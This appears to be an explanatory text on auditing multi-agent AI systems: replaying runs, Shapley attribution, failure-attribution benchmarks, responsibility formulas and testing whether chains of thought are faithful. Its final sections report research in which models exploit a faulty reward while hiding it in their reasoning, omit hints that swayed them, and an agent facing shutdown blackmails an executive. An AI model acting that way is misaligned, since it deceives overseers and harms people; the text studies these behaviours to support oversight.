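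Shah's software reports how often a replayed model takes the same action as in the log. The replay matched the log exactly when a model ran on the engineer's own machine with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

Providers also update hosted models. If the engineer compares last March's log with a replay from October, a difference could come from the update instead of the missing note. The engineer can avoid this by doing new runs with and without the note, alternating between them on the same day. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the replay tests only its successor.

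In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), the software saves the random numbers that helped to choose each token, then reuses them with an altered prompt. This estimates what a particular run would have produced with that prompt, whereas repeated runs show how often each result occurs. The company needs control over the sampling, which customers of a hosted model often lack. Shah adds that matching the random numbers becomes difficult once the two texts diverge.

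### Forty runs of the supplier analysis

Suppose the engineer keeps A in the input throughout and runs the analyst ten times under each of four conditions. The results below are invented.

| Inputs besides A | "Do not renew" in ten runs |
|---|---|
| B and M | 9 |
| M only | 8 |
| B only | 2 |
| Neither | 1 |

Removing M while B stays in the input reduces the count from 9 to 2. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if M made no difference. The 20 runs contain 11 results of "do not renew". There are 167,960 ways to distribute 11 results among 20 runs, and 920 of them are at least as uneven as 9 and 2:

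p = 920 / 167,960 ≈ 0.0055

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the engineer can reasonably conclude that M influenced the advice.

Removing B while keeping M reduces the count only from 9 to 8, which is not a statistically significant change (p = 1). B may still have influenced the output. If removing B really lowered the probability from 90% to 80%, the engineer would need about 200 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

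Xu and colleagues measure change differently. They run each task twice in each condition, count how often runs from different conditions disagree, and subtract the average disagreement between runs from the same condition. If the supplier counts were exact probabilities, a run with M and a run without it would disagree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Two runs with M would disagree 18% of the time and two runs without it 32%, an average of 25%. Subtracting this average leaves 49 percentage points that chance does not explain. Two runs provide little evidence about a single decision, but Xu and colleagues average over many tasks.

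An input can change a decision without making it worse, so the researchers measure usefulness separately. In one experiment, Astra fixed bugs in 24 programs after reading which earlier patches had passed their tests. When the researchers swapped those test results between patches, Astra's first choice differed from the original in 60% of runs, but its final patch differed in only 17%. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.0 to 0.875. Astra could apply several patches during a run, which may be why it often recovered from the misleading test results.

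### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

With B and M both present, the share of "do not renew" is 0.9. With neither, it is 0.1. The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, divides this rise of 0.8 between the two inputs. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time and noting how much the share rises when each one arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order:

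| Order | Rise when B arrives | Rise when M arrives |
|---|---|---|
| B, then M | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| M, then B | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Average | **0.1** | **0.7** |

The values add up to 0.8, the whole rise. The remaining 0.1 comes from everything the engineer kept fixed, such as A, the instructions and the model itself. For n inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

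Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and v(S) is the result with only the inputs in S present. The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The formula does not remove sampling noise. B's value of 0.1 comes from two comparisons that each differed by one run in ten, so B's true value could easily be zero.

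### When either input would have been enough

Now suppose the analyst had also read N, the later note that ranks the supplier as the least reliable, and that either note alone is enough to turn the advice against renewal. In this version, the engineer keeps A and B in the input and varies only the notes:

| Notes in the input | "Do not renew" in ten runs |
|---|---|
| M and N | 9 |
| M only | 9 |
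| N only | 9 |
| Neither | 1 |

Removing M changes nothing, and neither does removing N. An engineer who removed one input at a time would conclude that the notes had no influence, although the count falls from 9 to 1 without them. Shapley values reveal the effect, because whichever note arrives first raises the share by 0.8 and the other adds nothing:

φ(M) = φ(N) = (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4

One philosophical tradition, which Halpern and Hitchcock associate with David Lewis in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), analyses causes through counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. The simplest version, that the effect would not have happened without the cause, fails when two causes are each sufficient. Halpern and Pearl's definition in *Causes and Explanations* can handle such cases because it considers whether the effect depends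 on the cause under certain contingencies, even if it does not in the actual situation. The advice does not depend on M when N is present, but it does in the contingency where N is absent, so M can still count as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl also argue that a causal claim holds only relative to a model of the situation, and two very similar models can lead to opposite conclusions. If the engineer treats "memory notes" as one input, deleting it reduces the count from 9 to 1, but if M and N are separate inputs, deleting either one alone has no effect. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgements of actual causation are subjective, because someone has to choose the model. An audit should therefore state which inputs the engineer grouped together. The provenance graph can help with that choice by showing that N came from M, which makes them natural candidates for joint removal.

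The company could not work out how to fix the problem from the Shapley values alone. If the analyst instead advised against renewal in 9 of 10 runs with both notes, but in only 1 of 10 with either note alone or with neither, each note would still have a value of 0.4. Removing one note would then be enough, whereas in the original case the company has to remove both. The engineer should therefore keep the counts for each combination of notes as well as the Shapley values.

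Removing one input at a time also misleads when two causes work only together, because it credits each with the whole effect. Shah tested this on a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 split the blame almost equally between them, and an irrelevant third step got about zero. The estimates added up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. This confirms that the calculation works in a simulation with built-in causes, but a real agent may be less orderly.

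### The cost of testing combinations

With ten inputs and ten runs per condition, removing one input at a time takes 110 runs, including the baseline. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰ × 10 = 10,240 runs, and each extra input doubles that number. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns that documents gathered for the same question tend to overlap, and removing one at a time is least reliable when they do.

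A company could start by removing inputs in groups, such as all the memory notes at once. If the advice changes, the engineer can test individual notes. If the advice stays the same, the notes may still matter, since another document could contain the same information or two notes could cancel each other out.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, saves runs by testing random combinations. It takes a statement that a model has already written and works as follows:

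1. Divide the model's input into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, with each source having a 50% chance of removal.
3. Calculate how probable the original statement would be with the remaining sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a simple formula in which each source adds a fixed amount to a rescaled version of that probability. The fitting method sets most of these amounts to zero, and the rest are the sources' scores.

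The small number of repetitions is enough because most statements depend on only a few sources. In one example, 32 calculations were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. In tests on question answering and news summaries with two small open models, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives. These included removing one source at a time and reading the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how strongly each token draws on the others. ContextCite also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the input as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

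Its formula assumes that the effects of sources add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails when many sources contain the same information. If ten notes repeated M's claim, a random selection would remove all ten once in 1,024 tries on average, so 32 tries would probably not reveal their joint effect. Users can check the formula by testing its predictions on a few more random removals.

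ContextCite can also miss indirect sources. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for it. A similar problem occurs between agents. In the supplier report, the writer's only source was the analyst's advice, so ContextCite would trace the report only to that advice unless the engineer also applied it to the analyst.

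### AgentSHAP and the removal of agents' contributions

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each of an agent's tools contributed to a response. It removes each tool in turn, tries a random sample of other combinations, and compares each new response with the original. For eight tools, sampling half of the remaining combinations takes about 130 runs instead of 256.

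Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on simple requests, such as a calculation or a stock price. In repeated tests on nine prompts with three tools, the expected tool always ranked first. After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts, and its average score was 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones. These are easy cases, since a calculation has one obvious tool. The method also measures the effect of having access to a tool, not the effect of what the tool returned. For the supplier run, it might show that the memory mattered without identifying M.

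The same approach can compare agents. *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, by Slany, Amling and colleagues, tested it with one agent that predicted a company's stock market return and another that predicted the average return in its sector. Each agent supplied the factors behind its prediction, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a comparison. For each of 100 companies, the researchers removed one agent's material at a time, had the model write the comparison again, and scored how far the text changed. Removing relevant material raised the scores as expected, but the scores did not add up to the effect of removing everything. The sector agent also tended to score lower, even when the instructions told the model to focus on the sector. The researchers call their results preliminary.

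An agent's score also depends on its place in the workflow, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues. In the supplier run, removing the analyst's advice would leave the writer with nothing to report, so the analyst would get a high score even if it had only repeated M.

AgentSHAP and the method by Slany and colleagues measure change by comparing embeddings of the texts. Embeddings capture more than shared words, but their similarity does not measure whether the decision changed. "The company should renew the contract" and "The company should not renew the contract" have nearly the same wording and topic, so they may get a high similarity score. Two reports that both advise against renewal may get a lower score because one is longer or discusses different details.

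The problem appears in Slany and colleagues' own example, in which a user asks for a summary of the publications of a researcher called Ina Marie. When the software removes her record, the new summary no longer mentions her, but that record's importance score is only 0.05. The record of her research area scores 0.23, although the summary produced without it still names her and refers to auditing.

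Similarity scores also do not show whether a change made the text more accurate, and with one run per condition, they cannot separate the effect of the removal from ordinary variation in wording. For the supplier advice, the engineer can avoid most of these problems by having the analyst end each run with "renew" or "do not renew" and counting those answers. The baseline runs need the same instruction, because it could itself change the advice.

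## Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Replays can show that the false memory note M turned the analyst against renewal. To repair the system, an engineer also has to decide which agent should have acted differently and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. It begins with a run that has already failed, so suppose the company now knows that the supplier delivers on time and has strong accounts, and agrees that the right answer was "renew".

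### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which experts have marked the agent and step at fault. They look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ₍ₜ₎) = 0

Here τ is the run as it happened, τ₍ₜ₎ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

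Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduced another benchmark, TraceElephant, with a different target. They look for the earliest step after which the run can no longer succeed:

t* = the smallest t for which every possible continuation after step t fails

These targets can point to different agents. Assume that the coordinator could have sent the analysis back at step 4, and that the writer is only allowed to put the approved advice into words.

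| Step | Would correcting this step rescue the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordinator assigns the work | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2. Searcher returns A and B | No mistake to correct | Yes |
| 3. Analyst advises against renewal | Yes | Yes, if the coordinator sends the analysis back |
| 4. Coordinator approves the analysis | Yes | No |
| 5. Writer reports "do not renew" | No | No |

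Under Who&When's definition, the analyst is responsible, because step 3 is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, but under TraceElephant's, the coordinator is responsible, because success was still possible until step 4. An engineer who blames the analyst might give it a tool for checking deliveries, while one who blames the coordinator might make it read the evidence before approving anything, and both repairs would help.

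Chen and colleagues blame a later agent only if catching such errors was its job. If the coordinator had been instructed only to pass analyses on, the run would have been lost at step 3, and the analyst would be to blame under both definitions. Annotators cannot apply "every possible continuation" literally, because almost any continuation has some small chance of occurring, so they have to judge which continuations were realistic.

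Neither definition can identify the agent that misread the email and wrote M, because it did so in another run three months earlier. An engineer who looked only at the failed run might repair the analyst and leave M in the memory for other agents to find.

### Who&When and its first results

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Software assembled 126 of these systems, building a separate team of GPT-4o agents for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents that produced 58 logs, some as long as 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical questions that require web searches and other tools.

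Three experts spent about 84 hours in total choosing one agent and one step for each log. Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o do the same task. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it picks which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

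The table averages the results over both groups of logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures are 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, but they come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once helped GPT-4o compare the agents' behaviour, but with this method it identified the step less often than random guessing would. Step accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, to nearly zero for logs with more than 90 steps.

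Each method's individual attributions were unreliable, but its totals over all the Magentic-One logs correctly showed that the web-browsing agent was most often at fault. A company could therefore use such totals to decide which agent to improve first.

### Scores by October 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on Who&When with ordinary prompts. Other researchers have built methods specifically for the task, including CHIEF (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*) and StepFinder (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

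| Approach | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4o result in the 2025 Who&When paper | 54.3% | 25.5% | 57.0% | 12.3% |
| Best newer model, ordinary prompt | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| CHIEF | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| StepFinder | – | 29.6% | – | 23.0% |

In the first row, the Magentic-One scores come from a combined method in which GPT-4o read the whole log, named an agent, and then searched only that agent's steps for the mistake. In the second row, Claude Opus 5 achieved both agent scores, GPT-5.6 Terra the step score on short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 the step score on Magentic-One. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) claims the best step accuracy of any method so far. It reports gains over the previous best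 of 4.40 percentage points on short logs and 3.45 on Magentic-One, or two logs out of 58.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different test sets. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short logs and 28 logs from Magentic-One. If 39.3% means 11 logs out of 28, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The newer models may also have been trained on Who&When, which has been public since 2025.

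A method can even score well without reading the log, if the marked steps tend to fall in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore proposes comparing every method with three simple rules, one that always picks the first step, one the middle and one the last. Researchers choose the best rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half, and a method gets credit only if it beats that rule. This check matters especially for hand-built systems, because Chen and colleagues found that the decisive steps in these systems cluster early in the run.

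### How much fuller records help

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs rule out reliable attribution in at least 21% of the cases. In the supplier run, such a log would contain the analyst's advice but not M. The analyst would appear to have invented the late deliveries, so the engineer might rewrite the analyst's instructions instead of correcting the memory.

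TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs, including the agents' inputs. The runs come from Magentic-One, a system that assembles teams automatically, and a programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each system and its language model to save every request and reply. They also supply descriptions of the systems and working copies for rerunning them.

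Their most accurate method for reading these logs uses an agent of its own:

1. The agent looks through the outputs of all the steps to get an overview.
2. It opens the full input and output of any step that looks suspicious.
3. It moves back and forth between steps, for instance to find where a claim first appeared.
4. It submits one agent and one step as its answer.

For the supplier run, the overview would show that the advice mentions late deliveries, and the analyst's full input would show that this claim came from M.

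This method found the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3% when using GPT-4o and given the correct answer to each task. Without the inputs and system descriptions, the figures dropped to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues describe the 13-percentage-point difference in step accuracy as a 76% improvement, which is relative to the 17% baseline. The inputs mattered more than the descriptions. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the descriptions reduced it to 23%.

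Adding replay raised step accuracy to 33.3%, which means the correct step was identified in about seven more of the 220 runs. The agent proposes up to three suspected steps. For each one, the software reruns the system up to that step, changes the step's input to steer the agent acting there away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps without continuing to the end of the task. A good result therefore shows that the agents' behaviour improved over those steps, but not that the correction would have made the run succeed.

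### A method that builds a causal graph

CHIEF turns a log into a graph before it looks for the mistake. A language model does most of the work:

1. It divides the task into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar tasks as a guide, and checks the division against the log.
2. For each agent in a subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
3. It links subtasks, agents and steps, and notes which data passed from one step to another.
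4. It writes a standard for each subtask, consisting of a goal, preconditions, key evidence and criteria for success.
5. Starting from the last subtask, it looks for subtasks that missed their standard, then for the agents and steps within them that went wrong.
6. It removes suspects that only passed on an earlier error, or whose error a later step repaired.

When a failure involves agents repeating the same actions without progress, CHIEF attributes it to the planning agent if that agent kept giving the same order despite error messages. If the planning agent tried sensible alternatives that kept failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to the agent carrying out the orders.

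For the supplier analysis, the standard might require delivery records for any claim about late deliveries, and the advice would not meet that standard. CHIEF would trace the claim back to M, find no earlier step in the run that produced the note, and probably attribute the failure to the analyst.

CHIEF uses a language model to infer the links and standards in this graph. It also uses the model for the final judgement about what would have happened otherwise, because it doesn't rerun anything. A company that records which step used which artifact could take many of the links from its log and use the model only for the rest. CHIEF's worked solutions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supply Who&When's questions. A company with unusual tasks may have no such solutions and should not expect the same accuracy.

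Liao and colleagues' method starts from the wrong answer and traces back to every step that supplied information for it. It then moves forward through those steps and marks where an error entered, changed, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops. The language model then receives at most four candidates and judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, again without a rerun.

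### Scoring steps without generating text

StepFinder doesn't ask a language model for a verdict. It calculates a score for each step:

1. A small model turns the text of each step and the name of its agent into embeddings.
2. A neural network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, so that its representation of each step reflects what came before and after.
3. The network compares every step with every other one and gives extra weight to steps by the same agent.
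4. It scores each step and adjusts the scores for abrupt changes and for position.
5. It picks the step with the highest score.

The adjustment in step 4 is:

final score = sₜ + βΔₜ + γbₜ, where bₜ = −(t − 1)/(T − 1)

Here sₜ is the network's own score for step t, Δₜ measures how sharply the run changes around that step, and T is the number of steps. β and γ control how much the adjustments count. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.4 for short logs. With that setting, the analyst's step 3 in the five-step supplier run would lose 0.2 because of its position, and the coordinator's step 4 would lose 0.3. If the two steps were otherwise tied, StepFinder would pick the analyst's.

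Zhu and colleagues include this penalty because late anomalies are often consequences of early mistakes. It fits Who&When's definition but would often conflict with TraceElephant's, under which a later agent can be blamed for missing an earlier error. Without the penalty, StepFinder's accuracy falls from 29.6% to 27.0% on short logs and from 23.0% to 20.1% on Magentic-One, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on the penalty. The network may still have learned from its training data where mistakes typically occur.

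The training data consist of 4,168 failed runs. To get that many, Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite real failures with different mistakes and mark the faulty step in each. The generated failures may be tidier than real ones.

StepFinder's main advantage is speed. It takes 0.61 seconds for a short log, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest GPT-4o method. Newer models with ordinary prompts now find the right step more often, but StepFinder could still produce a shortlist for a person to check. With settings chosen for this purpose, its top three steps included the right one in 64.8% of short logs and 35.1% of Magentic-One logs. StepFinder gives no reasons for its choices. It scores only steps, so *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts the agent that acted at the chosen step as StepFinder's choice of agent.

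### Models that locate a step without naming it

Zheng and colleagues also investigated why models do this task badly. They suspected that a model may contain information about the faulty step that does not reach its answer. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads). For each step in a log, the probe multiplies the activations at the last token by learned weights and adds up the results. It then picks the step with the highest total.

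The researchers tested seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters on both groups of logs. In all 14 combinations of model and log group, the probe found the right step more often than the best of three prompting methods. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for prompting. On the Magentic-One logs, the probe found it in 28.6% and prompting in 7.1%.

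Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the models' answers. Attention heads are components that control which earlier text a model draws on. The researchers called the heads that tended to focus on the faulty step "locator heads", and those with the most effect on the answer "writer heads". They altered the writer heads to favour the step that most locator heads had focused on. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompting method in all 14 combinations, and Qwen 7B reached 30.2% on short logs, but agent accuracy was lower in three combinations.

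They conclude that the models encode the step internally but don't give it in their answers. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the probes were trained on logs with marked steps, while prompting involved no such training. Part of the probes' advantage may come from learning where annotators tend to place the mark. The gap may also be smaller in stronger models. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% on short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3% on Magentic-One, both higher than every probe result for the small models. Engineers would need access to a model's internals to use either technique.

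### Disagreement and failures with several causes

All these scores treat the experts' choice as correct, but the experts often found it hard to choose. Who&When's three annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. TraceElephant reports a Krippendorff's alpha before discussion of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both teams then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were. A method marked wrong on a step may have picked one that an expert also picked at first.

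Failures with more than one cause often create doubt about which mistake to blame. Zhang and colleagues report that several agents made mistakes in many of the logs, and annotators had to pick the most serious mistake, which could be subjective. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead has annotators mark every action as correct or incorrect and record each repeated error. For the supplier run, they might mark errors by both the analyst, which relied on an unchecked note, and the coordinator, which approved the advice without asking for evidence. The company would then know of both possible repairs but would still need replays to find out which errors affected the result.

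A single label is especially misleading when two errors are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose two analysts work one after the other, both wrongly advise against renewal, and the coordinator must reject the supplier if either advises against it. Correcting only one analyst would not prevent the failure, so neither error seems decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition avoids this result by assuming that later actions also change "to ensure correctness". It therefore assigns all the blame to the first analyst, although the second made the same mistake independently.

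### From fault to responsibility

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, finds that most systems cannot yet use a diagnosis to reorganise themselves, so people have to make the repairs. People also have to answer for the harm. Blaming the analyst for step 3 does not settle whether the supplier should complain to the IT department, the company that built the agents or the provider of the model.

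Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate such responsibility. They first measure how much each party contributed to the harm:

κ(p) = Pr(harm | run) − Pr(harm | run without p's decisions)

Here p is a person or organisation, and κ(p) is the probability of the harm in the actual run minus its probability if p's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised. Each party is accountable for the components it developed, deployed or maintained.

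They then multiply the contribution by 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm and by 0 if it could not. The test is what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by neglecting its safety checks. Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to this product. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as standards or certification bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

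Suppose the supplier had a 90% chance of wrongly losing its contract. The IT department had let agents save notes without checks, and an outside vendor had built a coordinator that could approve advice without evidence. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Party | Chance of harm without its decision | Contribution | Foreseeable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT department | 20% | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
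| Coordinator's vendor | 60% | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | No | 0 |

The formula does not determine the IT department's final share, because "proportional" leaves the scale open and the institutions receive whatever is left. A split of 70% for the department and 30% for the institutions meets all of Hu and colleagues' conditions, but so does 10% and 90%. Foreseeability is also all or nothing, so a party that should have foreseen a slight risk counts the same as one that ignored repeated warnings.

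Redundant causes create a more serious problem. Suppose the analyst read two false notes, and the IT department was responsible for one and a contractor for the other. Either note was enough to make the analyst oppose renewal. Removing either one leaves the chance of harm at 90%, so both contributions are zero. Hu and colleagues have a rule against evading responsibility, but it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero. The institutions would therefore bear all the responsibility, even if both parties had foreseen the harm. Shapley values would give each party a share of the responsibility.

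Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" and do not claim that it can be observed directly, but they say their experiments show that it can be estimated while a system runs. They trained monitoring software on records of agents that browsed websites, served customers, used add-on skills or worked at a command line. At each step, the software estimated the risk that the run was about to fail. It did considerably better than both random scoring and a language model without special training.

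The monitors estimate how likely a run is to fail, which is at best the first half of the formula. Hu and colleagues never removed or neutralised a party's decisions, so they did not measure any party's contribution. In one of their warning states, a web agent types an unsuitable search query, with an estimated risk of 51%. They interpret this as the fault of the developer of the agent's skill, for failing to set limits on searches. The model, the user's instructions or a badly designed website might also have caused the query. A monitor like this could still help stop a run before it does damage.

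### The case for mandatory provenance

The formula has gaps, but Hu and colleagues also argue more generally that developers and operators should be required to produce provenance records. Components that each pass a safety check can cause harm in combination, which checking them individually won't reveal. In an open market for agents' tools, everyone benefits from testing combinations but only the tester pays, so each company has a reason to leave the testing to others unless the rules require it. Records must also be available during the run, because a log read afterwards cannot prevent an irreversible action.

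Before deployment, they would require a record of how all the components depend on one another, along with tests of every combination that could be active together. Each party would have to state its duties in advance. The companies involved would rehearse their incident response with real people and check that users understand what they are consenting to.

They consider the objection that such requirements are expensive, favour large companies and delay useful systems. They reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does, citing research on self-driving cars, where lack of public trust limited adoption more than technology did. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about delay, but it does not help a small company that cannot afford the tests. Even large companies could not meet the demand to test every combination, taken literally, because an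 agent that can load any of 20 skills together has more than a million combinations.

The other objection is that the parties will dispute any division of responsibility because their interests and values differ. Hu and colleagues divide responsibility into dimensions such as law, ethics and professional standards, and give each a weight. They reply that writing the weights down at least lets people see the value judgements and challenge them. They leave the choice of weights to the governance of each field and want the parties to set them before deployment. The supplier is not one of those parties, so unless the rules give it a say, the companies that might owe it compensation will choose the weights.

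## Checking the reasons that agents state

The supplier will want to know why it lost its contract as well as who was at fault. Agents often log their reasons, but these can differ from what led to their advice. The report to the purchasing officer gave the lawsuit as the reason, while the replays showed that the memory note M had changed the advice. The company therefore needs to test the agents' stated reasons before it repeats them to the supplier.

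### Three kinds of stated reason

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The analyst might write that the accounts look sound, that a note reports late deliveries and that a customer is suing, and then weigh these points. Some providers show their customers only a summary of this text, which can omit a reason.

An agent may also send a rationale to another agent. For example, the analyst told the coordinator about the late deliveries and the lawsuit in its advice. Such a message is meant to get the advice approved, so it may be shorter and more confident than the reasoning that came before it.

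The third kind is an account given afterwards. If the officer asks the writer the next day why it advised against renewal, the software sends the model the question and perhaps the old report. The model then writes a likely answer from that text. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behaviour can also be coherent without identifying what caused it.

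In a provenance graph, all three are declared links, which are based on the agent's own statements. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model reads it while producing the answer. An account written the next day is the weakest of the three because it cannot have influenced the decision.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a chain of thought leaves out an influence, researchers can plant one. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

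1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A.
3. They selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They checked whether the chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

After a correction for switches due to chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that the models should not have used, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when they mentioned it (about 1,440), so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

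In a second experiment, the researchers trained models with a faulty scoring system that rewarded wrong answers if a hint pointed to them. The models learned to exploit the fault in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six versions of the experiment, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed almost every case.

The company could run the same test on the note M. It already has replays of the analyst with and without M. An engineer can read the reasoning from the runs with M and count how often it mentions late deliveries. A high count would suggest that this model's reasoning is a fair guide to this type of decision.

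Hint tests cover only the influences that someone thought to plant. The hints are also easy to follow. A model can copy an answer that the hint attributes to a professor without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. A chain of thought that mentions a hint may still overstate or understate how much the hint affected the answer.

### Changing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic compared answers given with and without the reasoning. On a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers. On three of the eight sets of questions, it changed fewer than 10%, so most of those answers did not depend on it.

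*Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, tests single sentences. The software cuts off a chain of thought just before a sentence and has the model continue from there 100 times. It then compares the final answers after the original sentence with those from continuations in which the model wrote something different in its place. The importance of the sentence is:

importance = Σ p′(a) log₂ [p′(a) / p(a)]

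Here p(a) is the probability of answer a after the original sentence, and p′(a) is its probability after a different one. Suppose the analyst writes "late deliveries are the main risk". If it then advises against renewal 85% of the time, but only 40% of the time when it writes something else at that point, the importance is:

0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.85) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.15) ≈ 0.77 bits

A sentence that makes no difference to the answers scores zero.

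In one example from Bogdan and colleagues' paper, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. The model's reasoning changes course at a sentence that proposes converting the number to decimal to check. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences like this, which make a plan or express doubt about an earlier step, tended to matter more than sentences that carried out calculations.

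The method needs 10,000 continuations for a chain of 100 sentences, so a company would probably test only the few sentences that it wants to quote to the supplier.

Some of the same researchers applied resampling to motives in *Thought Branches* (2025). In their test scenario, an agent learns that it will be shut down and has the opportunity to blackmail an executive. The agent's reasoning sometimes included sentences about preserving itself. Replacing those sentences had little effect on how often it blackmailed the executive, even though self-preservation looks like an obvious motive. The paper also studied hints that influenced an answer without being mentioned. These hints changed the reasoning slightly at many points, and the effect persisted even after the researchers removed the hint. M could likewise have made the analyst's whole assessment more negative without appearing in it.

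### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

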